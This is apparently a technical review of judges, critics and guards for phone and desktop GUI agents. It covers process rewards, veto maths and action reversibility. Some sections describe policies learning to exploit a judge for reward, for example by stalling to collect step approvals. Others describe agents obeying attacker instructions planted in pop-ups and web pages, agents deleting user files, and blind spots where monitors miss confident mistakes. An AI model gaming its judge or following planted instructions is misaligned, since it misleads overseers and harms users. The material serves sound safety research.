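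Training on the filtered set led to four more completed tasks than training on the full set. To keep the amount of training similar, the researchers went through the full set once and the filtered set twice. They did not test two passes through a random subset of the same size, so some of the gain may have come from repetition.

A judge's mistakes matter less when it filters training data than when it checks actions on a live phone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 steps are right, and the judge keeps 85% of the right steps and half of the wrong ones. The filtered set has 510 right and 200 wrong steps, so the share of right steps rises from 60% to about 72%. The judge also discards 90 right steps, but these can be replaced by collecting more. On a live phone, each of those 90 rejections would have interrupted an agent that was acting correctly.

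### Waiting until the action has run

A judge that protects a live device has to decide before the tap runs. In training, a program can run the tap on an emulated phone, examine the result and then reset the phone. GUI-Shepherd does not use the result as evidence, but several systems from 2026 do.

*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores an action after it runs, using a judge that compares the screenshots from before and after the action and reads the history of earlier actions. This score is added to the outcome reward. The agent completed 17.1% of tasks on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, compared with 14.5% when trained on whole episodes with GRPO. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the result does not show how much the later screenshot helped.

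*StainFlow* lists the things in a task that a screenshot can show, such as a file name, and tracks when they appear or change during the episode. It uses this record to find the important steps and gather the screenshots needed to judge them. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B with an outcome reward alone or with one of several process rewards added. The versions of StainFlow and OS-Themis below both use a 9-billion-parameter judge.

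| Process reward | What the judge examines | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy untrained | | 48.3% |
| None, outcome reward only | | 54.3% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | The screen before the action | 56.0% |
| StainFlow, local version | One step before and after | 56.9% |
| OS-Themis | Milestones in the whole episode | 58.6% |
| StainFlow | Relevant steps from the whole episode | 60.3% |

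Judging actions in advance led to two more completed tasks than the outcome reward did. The local version of StainFlow completed one more task than that, and the full version completed another four. This suggests that showing the judge the immediate result helps less than showing it the rest of the episode, although each difference is small and the judges also differ in other ways. With a 27-billion-parameter judge, StainFlow reached 62.3%.

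The relevant evidence was often many steps away. For the steps that StainFlow examined, the linked screenshots spanned an average of about 8 steps on websites and 14 on macOS.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, divide the finished episode into groups of steps with the same subgoal. A judge scores each action in light of the later actions in its group, then scores how much the group contributed to the task. The process reward is

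action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An action that earns 0.8 gets only 0.08 if its group contributes nothing, but 0.656 if the group also earns 0.8. A judge scoring actions before they run cannot make this correction, because it cannot tell whether a sensible-looking step will be part of a useless detour.

StainFlow combines the two kinds of reward in the same way as Shang and colleagues. Both methods measure how many standard deviations an episode's outcome reward is from the average for attempts at the same task, and how many each step's process reward is from the average for all steps in those attempts. They then add half of the second number to the first. Suppose a failed episode is 1 standard deviation below average and opening the recording's menu scores 1.2 above average. The total is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so training still discourages this good step, though less than it discourages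 a bad one. Training encourages a step in a failed episode only if its process reward is very high, in this example more than 2 standard deviations above average.

On 140 OSWorld tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the policy, Shang and colleagues report these averages over three evaluations:

| Training reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 22.6% |
| Outcome only | 30.4% |
| Outcome plus SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4% |
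| Outcome plus grouped step scores | 34.5% |

The standard deviations are 3 to 6 points, so the order is only suggestive. On the 65 tasks outside the training set, the grouped rewards gave 9.2% and the outcome reward gave 6.2%, a difference of two tasks.

Process rewards can be worse than none if the steps are poorly grouped. On the presentation tasks, Shang and colleagues got 43.3% with their groups and 41.6% with the outcome reward alone, but 38.1% when they judged steps in fixed windows of five screenshots.

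*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges the whole episode and replaces the benchmark's own rule-based success check as the training reward. It writes a text summary of every step, looks up individual screenshots when it needs a detail, and scores both the episode and its steps. The reward is the episode score plus twice the average step score, and every step in the episode gets the same credit. Across two policies and three groups of OSWorld tasks, test success averaged 29.8% after training with SeekJudge and 26.5% after training with the rule-based check.

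When Wan and colleagues gave each step credit for its own score, results did not improve consistently. Average success fell by 3.4 points with one policy and hardly changed with the other. This is evidence that more precise credit does not always improve training. Shang and colleagues' gains suggest that it can help, but they used a different judge and kept the rule-based outcome reward.

Even a complete set of screenshots can leave out a fact needed to judge success, such as whether the agent saved a file. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a judge send a second agent into the app after the episode to look for it. If a task requires notes on every slide, finding one slide without notes is enough to show that the first agent failed. Untrained judges, including GPT-5.4, agreed with the true outcome in about 68% to 70% of cases, compared with 74.1% for a trained judge with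 4 billion parameters. The method suits training well because it does not matter if the inspection disturbs an emulated device.

Waiting for evidence doesn't have to slow training much. Shang and colleagues collected 92.3 episodes per hour without process rewards and 60.3 when each episode had to wait for the previous one's scores. When they scored finished episodes in the background, the rate rose to 87.9.

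### Where judging in advance still helps training

In the available comparisons, later evidence works better when a policy can practise freely on an emulator. None of them includes GUI-Shepherd, so the size of its disadvantage is unknown.

Judging an action in advance remains useful when nobody can execute it. AndroidControl's recordings show only what happened after one person's action, so if the policy proposes a different action, there is no resulting screen to examine. GUI-Shepherd can still score the proposal, which let Chen and colleagues train on eight proposals for each recorded screen.

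Judging actions before they run could also matter for training on physical phones, which ClawGUI supports. Resetting an emulator can restore a deleted recording, but no reset can recall a message sent from a real account. Such training would need a judge to block certain actions beforehand, even if another judge supplied the rewards later.

A later screenshot also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. Shang and colleagues examined 65 wrong verdicts by their judge and traced 27 to things it didn't know about the application, such as the right menu or formula. Another 15 were visual mistakes. In one, the task was to open the latest email in a folder. The judge treated 3/1/2024 as later than 12/1/2024 and gave full marks for opening the wrong message.

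### When the policy learns to please the judge

A mistake like this matters more in training than in a single live task. Suppose a judge usually approves opening the topmost email when the task is to open the latest one. A policy that tries different actions will sometimes open the topmost email and receive a high reward, whether or not that email is the latest. The next update makes the policy more likely to repeat the action, which earns it more mistaken rewards. Its score rises, while its success on the task may stay the same or fall.

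GUI-Shepherd's reward could encourage this in two ways. It has no term for completing the task, so no outcome check corrects a mistaken approval. It also rewards every approved step. If each approval is worth 1 and the policy can finish a task in three good steps, it would earn 3 by finishing, but up to 15 by opening and closing a useful menu until it reached Chen and colleagues' 15-step limit. A judge that sees only the current screen cannot recognise the repetition.

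Their trained policy completed more tasks than the original, so this kind of stalling cannot have dominated its behavior. But Chen and colleagues do not report episode lengths or compare the judge's approvals with real outcomes during training, which would show whether any stalling occurred. Averaging the step scores, as SeekJudge does, removes the direct incentive to take more steps.

Wan and colleagues made the comparison for judges of whole episodes. They checked every training episode with both the judge that supplied the reward and OSWorld's rule-based check. The table shows how much each pass rate rose over 75 training steps with Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy. It also shows the policy's success on separate test tasks.

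| Source of the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 25.6% |

CUAJudge is the clearest case of exploitation. Its pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the rules' at the start of training and 17.7 points higher by the end. The agent improved by 30 points according to CUAJudge, but by only about 5 according to the rules.

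The rules can also be wrong. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues had a person review 71 episodes on which rules and an AI judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The reviewer sided with the AI judge in 48 of them. Faulty rules could therefore explain some of the gap, but they do not easily explain why it grew so much during training or why the policy then did poorly on the test tasks.

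OS-Themis shows that a judge needs more than resistance to exploitation. Its verdicts drifted only 2.9 points from the rules, but it was much stricter than the rules throughout. A judge that rejects many successful episodes gives the policy few successes to learn from.

There is only indirect evidence on whether policies learn to exploit judges that score actions before they run. When StainFlow trained a policy with GUI-Critic-R1, the average step reward stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 throughout. It would probably have risen much higher if the policy had found an easy way to get good scores from the critic. But this training also included an outcome reward, which GUI-Shepherd's training does not.

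Using one judge in both roles creates a further risk. If GUI-Shepherd wrongly approves clicks on a certain kind of Delete button, training on its rewards makes the policy propose those clicks more often, and GUI-Shepherd will approve them again when it later selects actions. The policy's remaining mistakes would then be concentrated among those the judge is least able to catch. A developer could reduce this risk by using a differently trained judge in live use, or by collecting new labels on the trained policy's actions and updating the judge before using it again.

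## How accurate the judges are, and when a veto helps

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of screens and proposed actions, with no agent running. On the two main tests of this kind, trained critics and large general-purpose models mostly give the right verdict 60% to 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A judge with that accuracy can help one agent and harm another, depending on how often the agent is right without it.

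### Two offline tests

GUI-Critic-Test, which Wanyan and colleagues built alongside GUI-Critic-R1, has 1,188 examples with human-checked labels. Its three parts test how well the critic generalizes to new instructions, to phone apps that were not in its training data, and to websites.

| Judge | New instructions (656) | New apps (114) | Web (418) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 54.9% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
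| GUI-Critic-R1 | 69.2% | 58.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 62.3% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.3% | 64.3% | 65.6% |

Training raised the critic's accuracy by 14 points on new instructions. On new apps it added less than two points, or two more correct verdicts out of 114, and both general-purpose models did better than the trained critic on new apps and on the web. The critic's suggestions also got worse as tasks differed more from its training data, matching the recorded action 52.4% of the time on new instructions, 47.4% on new apps and 39.5% on the web.

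The second test, OS-Critic Bench, comes from *OS-Oracle* and has 738 actions: 438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on websites. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed the actions on screens from public collections, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Human experts then decided whether each action advanced the task.

Comparing each action with the recorded answer would have taken less work, but it would have penalised judges for approving other workable routes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) makes the same objection to scoring agents against a single recorded path, because doing so tests how well they imitate that path.

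Accuracy on OS-Critic Bench hides large differences between judges. The accuracy A and the F1 score F again give estimates of the catch rate, and also of the false alarm rate. The right actions that the judge approved, as a share of all examples, come to

F(1 − A) / 2(1 − F)

For OS-Oracle-7B, the share of test actions that were right and approved is 0.728 × 0.320 / (2 × 0.272) = 0.428. Right actions make up half the test, so the critic approved about 86% of them and rejected 14%. Those rejections account for 7 of its 32 percentage points of error. The other 25 points come from approving half of the wrong actions.

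| Judge | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 69% | 33% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 50% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 59% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 46% | 22% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 30% | 11% |
| HIVIG's critic | 59.3% | 18% | 2% |

The estimated rates could be off by a few points. HIVIG's row is more certain because Lee and colleagues report its false alarm rate directly. They also note that OS-Critic Bench draws on the same collections as OS-Oracle-7B's training data, which gives that critic an advantage.

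GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B differ by only one correct verdict out of 738, but GPT-5 is much stricter. It catches more than two thirds of the wrong actions but also rejects a third of the right ones. OS-Oracle-7B lets half of the wrong actions through but interrupts the agent far less often.

### Newer tests

None of these scores covers the flagship models of late 2026. The more recent results come from tests that ask somewhat different questions.

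*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that a right-or-wrong label hides actions that would work but are not the best choice. Its benchmark, BBBench, has models rank many actions on the same screen. GPT-5 ranked the best action above a suboptimal one 77% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 81% of the time. When comparing a suboptimal action with one from the next class down, they were right only 60% and 62% of the time, and several other models did no better than chance. A veto has to make roughly this second distinction, because it should allow clumsy actions but block unacceptable ones.

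In October 2026 Shang and colleagues tested judges on CUARewardBench, a set of good and bad desktop actions. The judges work after the action has run, which makes the job easier. The best result was 81.2%, from their own method of grouping steps by subgoal, with Qwen3.6-27B as the model. They also list scores for GPT-5 under two established prompt templates, which show that the prompt affects how readily a judge rejects actions. Accuracy was similar, at 77.7% with the first template and 74.9% with the second, but the catch rate rose from 62% to 86% and the false alarm rate from 8% to 35%.

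### When a veto with one retry helps

Suppose the judge reviews only the policy's first proposal. If the judge rejects it, the policy tries again, and the device runs the second proposal without review, as in HIVIG. Let p be the chance that the first proposal is right, c the judge's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. Let q_w be the chance that the retry is right after a wrong first proposal, and q_r the chance that it is right after a right one.

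| First proposal | Verdict | How often | Chance that a right action runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approve | p(1 − f) | 1 |
| Right | Reject | p·f | q_r |
| Wrong | Approve | (1 − p)(1 − c) | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject | (1 − p)·c | q_w |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the agent's accuracy with the judge. Without the judge it is p, and the difference is

gain = (1 − p)·c·q_w − p·f·(1 − q_r)

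The first term counts errors that the veto repairs. The second counts right actions that the policy abandons for wrong ones.

The table shows a weaker and a stronger policy, each paired with a judge with c = 0.7 and f = 0.3, close to the estimate for GPT-5. I assume that a retry after a wrong proposal succeeds 40% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the retry chances in particular are guesses.

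| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| q_r | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Errors repaired | 0.30 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 8.4 points | 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.4 points |
| Right actions lost | 0.70 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.2 points | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.85 points |
| Gain per step | +4.2 points | −1.45 points |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but the weaker policy makes 30 errors in 100 steps and the stronger one makes 5. With the stronger policy, the judge rejects 3.5 wrong actions and 28.5 right ones, so about nine in ten of its vetoes are mistaken, compared with half for the weaker policy.

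Over ten steps with no recovery from errors, a loss of 1.45 points per step lowers the stronger agent's chance of completing the task from 60% to 51%. The weaker agent's chance rises from about 3% to 5%. Real agents recover from some errors, which makes both effects smaller.

Setting the gain to zero shows how good a judge has to be. It helps when

c / f > p(1 − q_r) / ((1 − p)·q_w)

The right-hand side is about 1.2 for the weaker policy and 4.75 for the stronger one, and this judge's ratio of 2.3 falls between them. A judge that catches 70% of errors can reject up to 60% of the weaker policy's correct actions before it does net harm, but only about 15% of the stronger policy's.

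### Why offline accuracy predicts live benefit poorly

The estimated rates from OS-Critic Bench can go into the same formula, with the same two imaginary policies.

| Judge | Accuracy | Gain, weaker policy | Gain, stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | +3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | +4.0 points | −0.3 points |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | +2.1 points | −0.4 points |
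| HIVIG's critic | 59.3% | +1.9 points | +0.2 points |

Only the least accurate judge helps the stronger policy, and the most accurate judge hurts it most. Accuracy on a balanced test weights missed errors and false alarms equally, but an agent that is right 95% of the time takes 19 correct actions for every error, and each correct action is a chance for a false alarm.

The results with Gemini-3-Flash agree with the formula, but only in direction, since the model's real values of p, q_w and q_r are unknown. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered its success rate, while HIVIG's critiques raised it on web tasks even without the running summary, although the two critics are only 0.2 points apart on OS-Critic Bench. Lee and colleagues describe their critic as a conservative filter, and 89.7% of its rejections on that benchmark were correct.

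If a judge could match GPT-5's rates before the action ran, the prompt template with few false alarms would add 0.5 points per step for the stronger policy, and the other template would subtract 1.6. Their accuracies alone, 77.7% and 74.9%, give little reason to expect opposite effects.

Neither offline test measures the retry chances, which depend on the policy as well as the judge, because the policy has to turn the rejection into a better action. When Lee and Choi's small agent was told that it was in a loop, it usually repeated the same action, so its q_w in that situation was low. A critic that names a good alternative can raise q_w, but a persuasive explanation of a mistaken veto lowers q_r. This may be why GPT-4o was a less useful critic than GUI-Critic-R1 in live tests on AndroidWorld, even though it judged OS-Critic Bench's phone actions more accurately (62.8% against 59.1%).

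The test actions also come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a weak agent by the standards of 2026, and many of its mistakes are probably easy to spot. A better policy makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so a judge is likely to catch a smaller share of them, while each false alarm matters more.

The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on what share of the judged actions were right. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a critic that checks an agent's planning agreed with people on 88.7% of steps, far above the scores in the tables here. But if 90% of the steps in a sample are right, a judge that approves everything scores 90%.

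Finally, some steps matter more to the task than others. Bu and colleagues had agents take over desktop tasks at set numbers of steps after a real mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake, but 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Mistakes in planning or in tracking progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks, and some became recognisable only several steps later. A judge could therefore score well by catching stray clicks that the agent would have corrected anyway, while missing the mistakes that decide whether the task succeeds.

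### Judging only the doubtful steps

The formula also suggests reviewing only the steps where the policy is likely to be wrong. Suppose the stronger policy is right 80% of the time on a doubtful fifth of its steps and 98.75% of the time on the rest, which averages 95%. If the same judge reviews only the doubtful steps, the gain on those steps is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 3.2 percentage points. Averaged over all steps, the agent gains about 0.6 points instead of losing 1.45. But retries are probably less reliable on hard steps, and if q_r drops to 0.8 there, the average gain falls to about 0.2 points.

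This works only if something can find the doubtful steps cheaply. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026). To save money on large models, its system runs a small policy by default, while two lightweight text classifiers read the policy's recent reasoning and actions at every step. When one classifier detects that the agent is stuck, a large model takes over. When the other detects that the agent has reached a milestone, the large model compares the current screenshot with the one from the last milestone and takes over if the task has gone off course.

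| OSWorld setup | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (EvoCUA-8B) | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Both, with checks at fixed intervals | 55.1% | $0.07 |
| Both, with checks where the classifiers fire | 58.2% | $0.051 |
| Large model alone (Kimi K2.5) | 60.1% | $0.132 |

The selective system recovered most of the large model's advantage for well under half its cost. Choosing which steps to check also worked better than checking every few steps, by about 11 tasks here and by a wider margin on WebArena, where the success rates were 58.8% and 52.5%.

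The large model still took about 40% of the steps, so the saving did not come from rare interventions. This is also not a test of vetoes, because the large model replaces the small one as the policy, and some of the improvement comes from its better actions rather than from any verdict. The classifiers also respond to trouble that has already started. Failed runs of EvoCUA-8B were on average 2.8 times as long as successful ones, which gives a detector of stuck agents many steps of evidence, but a single wrong press of Delete gives no such warning beforehand.

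Accuracy is also misleading for the classifiers. Against labels from a stronger model, the stuck detector was 93.9% accurate and the milestone detector 94.1%. But milestones are so rare that a detector that never fired would have been right about 93% of the time, judging by the reported precision and recall. The milestone detector found 65% of the milestones, and 41% of its alerts were false.

Other signals are available before the action runs. V-Droid's developers used the spread of the verifier's scores to find doubtful steps, with moderate success. Bu and colleagues sample several actions from the policy on the same screen and have a critic judge each one. They use the share it approves to estimate how fragile the policy is at that point and choose where to collect training data. Doing this in live use would require several extra model calls at every step, which would remove much of the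 benefit.

All these methods depend on some sign of doubt, so they miss confident mistakes. COMMITJIT, the guard from *Screenshots Are Not State*, selects steps by their consequences instead. It skips navigation and checks only commits, the actions that change stored data, such as saving a record or sending a message. According to the paper, a typical office workflow has 15 to 60 actions, of which one to three are commits.

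It argues that false alarms add up over many steps. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of right actions, independently at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 25 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72.3%. With three checks, it is 14.3%. The 72.3% figure matters mainly for a system that stops at the first rejection. If the policy can retry and is right nine times in ten, the chance of losing a right action somewhere in the 25 steps is about 12%.

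The paper also proves that checking only the commits catches every error in stored data that checking every step would. This follows from its definition of a commit, but in practice the guard has to recognise which steps are commits. For example, clicking a bin icon that deletes a file without confirmation can look like ordinary navigation.

Even with fewer checks, an agent can still interrupt people often. In 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, COMMITJIT cut silent errors from 32 to 1 by handing 45 of the runs to a person. A silent error occurs when the agent reports success on a task that it failed or completed against the rules. The share of runs that the agent finished correctly by itself fell from 38.5% to 11.5%. On 20 risky desktop tasks, the same approach reduced silent errors from 35% to 5%, and the agent completed 60% of the tasks with or without it.

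## Actions that cannot be undone: what the judges catch and miss

COMMITJIT checks only commits, but it still treats all changes to stored data alike, even though an agent can reverse many of them. For example, if an agent deletes a recording by mistake, the user can restore it in a few seconds if the app moves deleted files to a trash folder, but not if the app erases them immediately.

### What makes an action reversible

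Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent can put that state back with the permissions it already has, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deleted item can be restored from a trash folder until the app empties it. If an email service holds each message for ten seconds, the sender can cancel it during that time, but no command can undo the send once the recipient has the message. A confirmation dialog gives a judge a second chance to stop a deletion, but it doesn't make the deletion reversible.

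Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples below illustrate the classes with everyday phone use.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Opening a menu | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Moving a recording to the trash | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Compensable at a known cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
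| R3 | Hard to recover | Changing who can open a file | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a private document to a stranger | Never act without authorisation |

The same action can belong to different classes in different programs. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved drafts in a rich-text editor. Safari was operated by a different method, so the browser may not be the only cause of the difference. A judge with only a screenshot of the form would have little basis for predicting any of these outcomes.

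Undoing a mistake can also do damage. In all eight tests where another person had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased that person's edits.

Rating actions is hard even for people who know the scheme. Waghmare and Sufi keep a registry of 536 tools that agents call directly, such as database commands. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe.

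*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that graphical apps often provide confirmation dialogs and undo, whereas a command such as rm -rf, which deletes a folder and its contents, takes effect immediately. But the way to undo an action varies. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) describes 8,642 training examples in which a model has to find the action that reverses the previous one. The examples never include the back button as a wrong answer, because its effect differs so much between apps. A judge that learned to find such reversals could look for one before an action runs, and treat the action as irreversible if it can't find one.

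### Progress and harm

Judges such as OS-Oracle-7B assess whether an action contributes to completing the task, not whether it would do damage. Scrolling the wrong way doesn't help, but it is harmless. An action can also complete the task and still do damage. In an example from Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, a user asks an agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds the history of other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys records that the user never mentioned.

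OS-Critic Bench, the test from *OS-Oracle*, gives a wrong scroll and a wrong deletion the same weight. Suppose a test contains 100 wrong actions, two of which are permanent deletions and the rest harmless. A judge that misses only the two deletions catches 98% of the mistakes. A second judge that catches both deletions but misses ten harmless mistakes catches only 90%, although most users would prefer the second judge.

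*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a test that covers only the consequences of actions. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a shopping cart is low-risk because the user can easily reverse it, while sending an email or deleting an account is high-risk.

General-purpose models missed many of the high-risk actions. OpenAI's o3 found between 26% and 51% of them, depending on the group of websites and the form of the input. GPT-4o-mini found 56% to 80%, but labelled only 40% to 58% of all actions correctly. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data helped a great deal:

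| Websites in the test | High-risk actions found before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New sites in familiar fields | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Little-visited sites | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Social media and entertainment, both absent from training | 22.3% | 66.8% |

Even the trained judge missed a third of the high-risk actions in unfamiliar fields. The models also raised false alarms about a "Checkout" button that only led to another page and about the intermediate steps of a passport application, where nothing is final until the agent presses Submit.

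WebGuard's risk labels are useful for deciding which actions deserve a closer look, but the user may have asked for a high-risk action, such as sending an email. A judge still has to compare the action with the request, and SeerGuard's training labels were sometimes assigned without that comparison.

### MisActBench

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, a paper from the ICML conference, combine the two questions. They call an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction rather than someone else's, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably be seen as part of the task. Clumsy or exploratory steps still count as aligned. Their benchmark, MisActBench, has 2,264 labelled actions from web and desktop tasks, of which 1,264 are aligned. The other 1,000 fall into three classes:

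- **Malicious instruction following** (562 actions): the agent obeys text that an attacker has placed on the screen, for example in a pop-up.
- **Harmful unintended behaviour** (210 actions): the agent does damage through its own mistake.
- **Other task-irrelevant behaviour** (228 actions): the agent does something pointless but harmless, such as opening an unrelated app.

Three people labelled each action independently, and their agreement was high.

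Ning and colleagues collected the malicious cases by running agents on four existing sets of attacks and keeping the runs in which the attack succeeded. Agents' own harmful mistakes were much rarer, with only about 26 in all those runs, so the researchers synthesised more. A language model took a normal run, chose one of 13 templates, such as "delete file", and adapted it to the task. An agent then carried out the harmful goal, and the researchers spliced its actions into the normal run. In one example, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as the user asked, then deletes the original video as if tidying up.

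By these numbers, about 184 of the 210 harmful actions are synthetic. The templates cover files, system settings and running code, but not purchases or messages. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists both among the damage that agents can do by accident through an app's interface. MisActBench is therefore weak evidence about unprompted mistakes in making purchases or sending messages.

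### DeAction

Ning and colleagues also built a judge, DeAction, which prompts an existing model rather than training a new one. It reviews each action before it runs:

1. In a quick check, the model decides whether the action is clearly a necessary step. If so, the action runs.
2. If there is any doubt, the model writes a four-part analysis. It looks for planted instructions on the screen, explains what the action does, predicts the result, and decides whether that result fits the user's request.
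3. If the model rejects the action, the agent receives the analysis and proposes another. DeAction reviews the new proposal too, for up to three rounds of correction.

After each executed action, the model also writes a short summary of what changed on the screen. DeAction uses these summaries instead of old screenshots, which made it more accurate in a test and cut its time per step from 18 to 11 seconds.

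The table compares DeAction with two earlier methods, all using GPT-5.1 Thinking. Precision is the share of rejected actions that were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that the method rejected.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 6.8% |

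A judge that rejected every action would have a precision of 44.2% on this benchmark, not far below that of the two earlier methods. DeAction wrongly rejected about 86 of the 1,264 aligned actions, a false alarm rate of 6.8%. This estimate is based on its precision of 89.9% and the 768 of 1,000 misaligned actions it caught, which together imply about 854 rejections in all.

DeAction caught 89.9% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 73.8% of the harmful mistakes and 67.7% of the irrelevant actions. (These rates average 81.4%, so they must come from a different run than the 76.8% in the table.) Planted instructions are easier to catch because they are usually visible as text. Among harmful mistakes and irrelevant actions, which involve no attacker, DeAction caught 72.5% in synthesised runs and 66.5% in ordinary runs. The synthesised runs therefore slightly overstate how well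 DeAction catches agents' own mistakes.

DeAction often blocks a harmful action without labelling it as harmful. When Ning and colleagues had it classify the actions it had rejected, it labelled only 49.4% of the harmful mistakes as harmful. The same seems to have happened when Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own set of actions. It labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe, but the published precision and recall figures imply that it labelled most of the remaining ones as unrelated to the task, which also blocks an action, and let only about a quarter through.

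### DeAction with live agents

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction with three agents, this time using the faster GPT-5.1 Instant. They took the attacks from 50 RedTeamCUA tasks, in which web pages contain an attacker's instructions, and the normal work from OSWorld.

| Agent | Successful attacks, without and with DeAction | Tasks completed under attack | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
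| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction's protection against attacks is large and consistent. The OSWorld differences are weaker evidence, because the scores without DeAction come from the public leaderboard rather than from new runs.

DeAction rejected 15.9% of the steps on OSWorld, where nobody was attacking the agent. Many of these rejections were probably false alarms, since the MisActBench results for GPT-5.1 Instant imply a false alarm rate of about 25%. Task success barely fell, probably because the agents could usually find another acceptable action. Across both sets of tasks, DeAction approved a revised action after 78% of its rejections.

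The reviews took 7.2 seconds of the average 28.1-second step. The quick check approved 45% of actions, in about 3 seconds each.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan measured how often an agent destroyed something by its own mistake, which neither live test did. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their 45 modified desktop tasks with and without a Gemini 3 Pro judge. Without the judge, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and caused some damage while completing the other 17. With it, the agent still completed 28 safely and caused damage in 15. The judge turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another damaging run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Without the judge, the agent did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something.

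### Why most alarms are false

Nearly half the actions in MisActBench are misaligned, but harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose that 1 action in 500 is harmful and that DeAction keeps the catch rate and false alarm rate it had with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Of 10,000 actions, 20 would be harmful and 9,980 harmless.

| | DeAction rejects | DeAction approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful actions | 20 × 0.768 ≈ 15 | 5 |
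| 9,980 harmless actions | 9,980 × 0.068 ≈ 680 | 9,300 |

Only about 15 of 695 rejections (2.2%) would be correct, compared with 89.9% on the benchmark. If a typical task takes 25 steps, it would have 1.7 false alarms on average. GPT-5.1 Instant, which rejects more often, would produce about 17 catches, 3 misses and 2,500 false alarms.

DeAction would need a false alarm rate of about 0.15%, less than a fortieth of its current rate, for half of its rejections to be correct. Judging only selected actions, as COMMITJIT does, would help. Suppose a program could pick out 500 of the 10,000 steps as possibly irreversible, including all 20 harmful ones. If DeAction's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same on those steps, it would still catch 15 harmful actions but raise only 33 false alarms, so about one rejection in three would be correct.

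### When to interrupt the user

A false alarm is a minor problem if the judge only asks the agent to try again, although the earlier gain formula shows that even a retry can reduce success. It is a bigger problem if the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of interrupting the user. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, and the user always recognises a harmful action, the only cost is C. The agent should therefore interrupt when

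p × L > C

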